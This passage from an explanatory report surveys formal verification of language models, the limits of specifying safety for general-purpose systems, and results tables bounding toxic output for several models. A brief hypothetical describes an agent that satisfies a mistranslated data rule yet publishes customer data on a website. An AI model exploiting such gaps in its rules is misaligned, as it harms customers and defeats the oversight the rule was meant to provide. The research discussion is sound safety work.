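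The systems verified in their experiments were also small. The models had one to six layers and classified reviews as positive or negative, and the properties covered changes to the embedding of only one word. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) computed bounds for individual attention heads of the language model GPT-2 small. The model has 144 of these heads, which perform attention in parallel. The bounds were typically four to twenty times as tight as those from linear bound propagation, but each covers one head's contribution, not the text the model writes. Ataei also proved that finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard when every token can vary within a box, even with only two tokens.

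A different approach keeps the prompt fixed and bounds the probability of a bad answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explores a model's possible answers token by token, starting with the most probable. Suppose answers can begin in three ways, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first leads only to acceptable answers and the second only to unacceptable ones, the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever follows the third. Exploring further narrows the range, and the bounds are valid at every stage.

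This works for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. A prompt is "safe" if acceptable answers have at least 90 percent of the probability, and "risky" otherwise.

| Model | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 |
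| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 |

These are real proofs about large models, but each covers one exact prompt and answers of at most 32 tokens. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. A "safe" prompt may still produce toxic text up to one time in ten. Another neural network classifies the answers, and any answer it classifies as non-toxic counts as acceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

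Most evidence about large models therefore comes from attacks and tests, which need only a way to run the model and judge its answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025. It notes that most defences, including training on human feedback (a standard way to make models behave as their developers want), have no provable guarantees. Earlier methods of estimating rare failures also give no guarantee of how accurate their estimates are, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

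### Whether general-purpose systems can be specified

Faster verifiers would not help prove a property that nobody can write down. Properties are harder to specify for a general-purpose model, which may write code in one conversation and give medical advice in the next, than for a collision-avoidance system, which has one purpose. Researchers disagree about whether useful specifications for general-purpose models are possible.

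The optimists' best argument is that a specification can limit what a system is able to do without defining good behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls determine what it can read or write, and that limits on data leaving the system hold. Much of this concerns ordinary software around the model, for which verification is far more mature. *AI Security Priorities* also predicts that AI coding agents will greatly reduce the expert labour such proofs require, which used to be the main obstacle.

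*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) expresses hope for quantitative guarantees like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that methods at the time could not provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* goes further, predicting that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

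Sceptics reply that the difficulty is in making the specification mean what people intend. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal rules usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong. A company might want an agent never to share customer data with outsiders, but the translated rule might check only the addresses of outgoing emails. The agent could satisfy that rule and still publish the data on a website. A proof that the agent follows the rule would make this mistake more dangerous, because people would trust the rule.

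The review also describes a test of agents that carry out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result, so, as with ACAS Xu, checking one step at a time was not enough.

On more theoretical grounds, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system has limits that more computing power cannot remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system's rules can capture. This rules out a verifier that settles every case, but it is weak evidence against proving useful properties of particular systems. Ordinary software has a similar limit. Urban and Miné point out that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, yet Astrée checks aircraft programs of a few million lines for certain kinds of error with very few false alarms.

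The optimists therefore have a strong case when the property concerns access and permissions, but the sceptics have the stronger case about what an agent does with the permissions it needs. A travel agent's software must be able to buy tickets, so even if it is proved to be unable to do anything else, it could still buy the wrong ones. To rule that out, someone would have to specify what each customer wanted.
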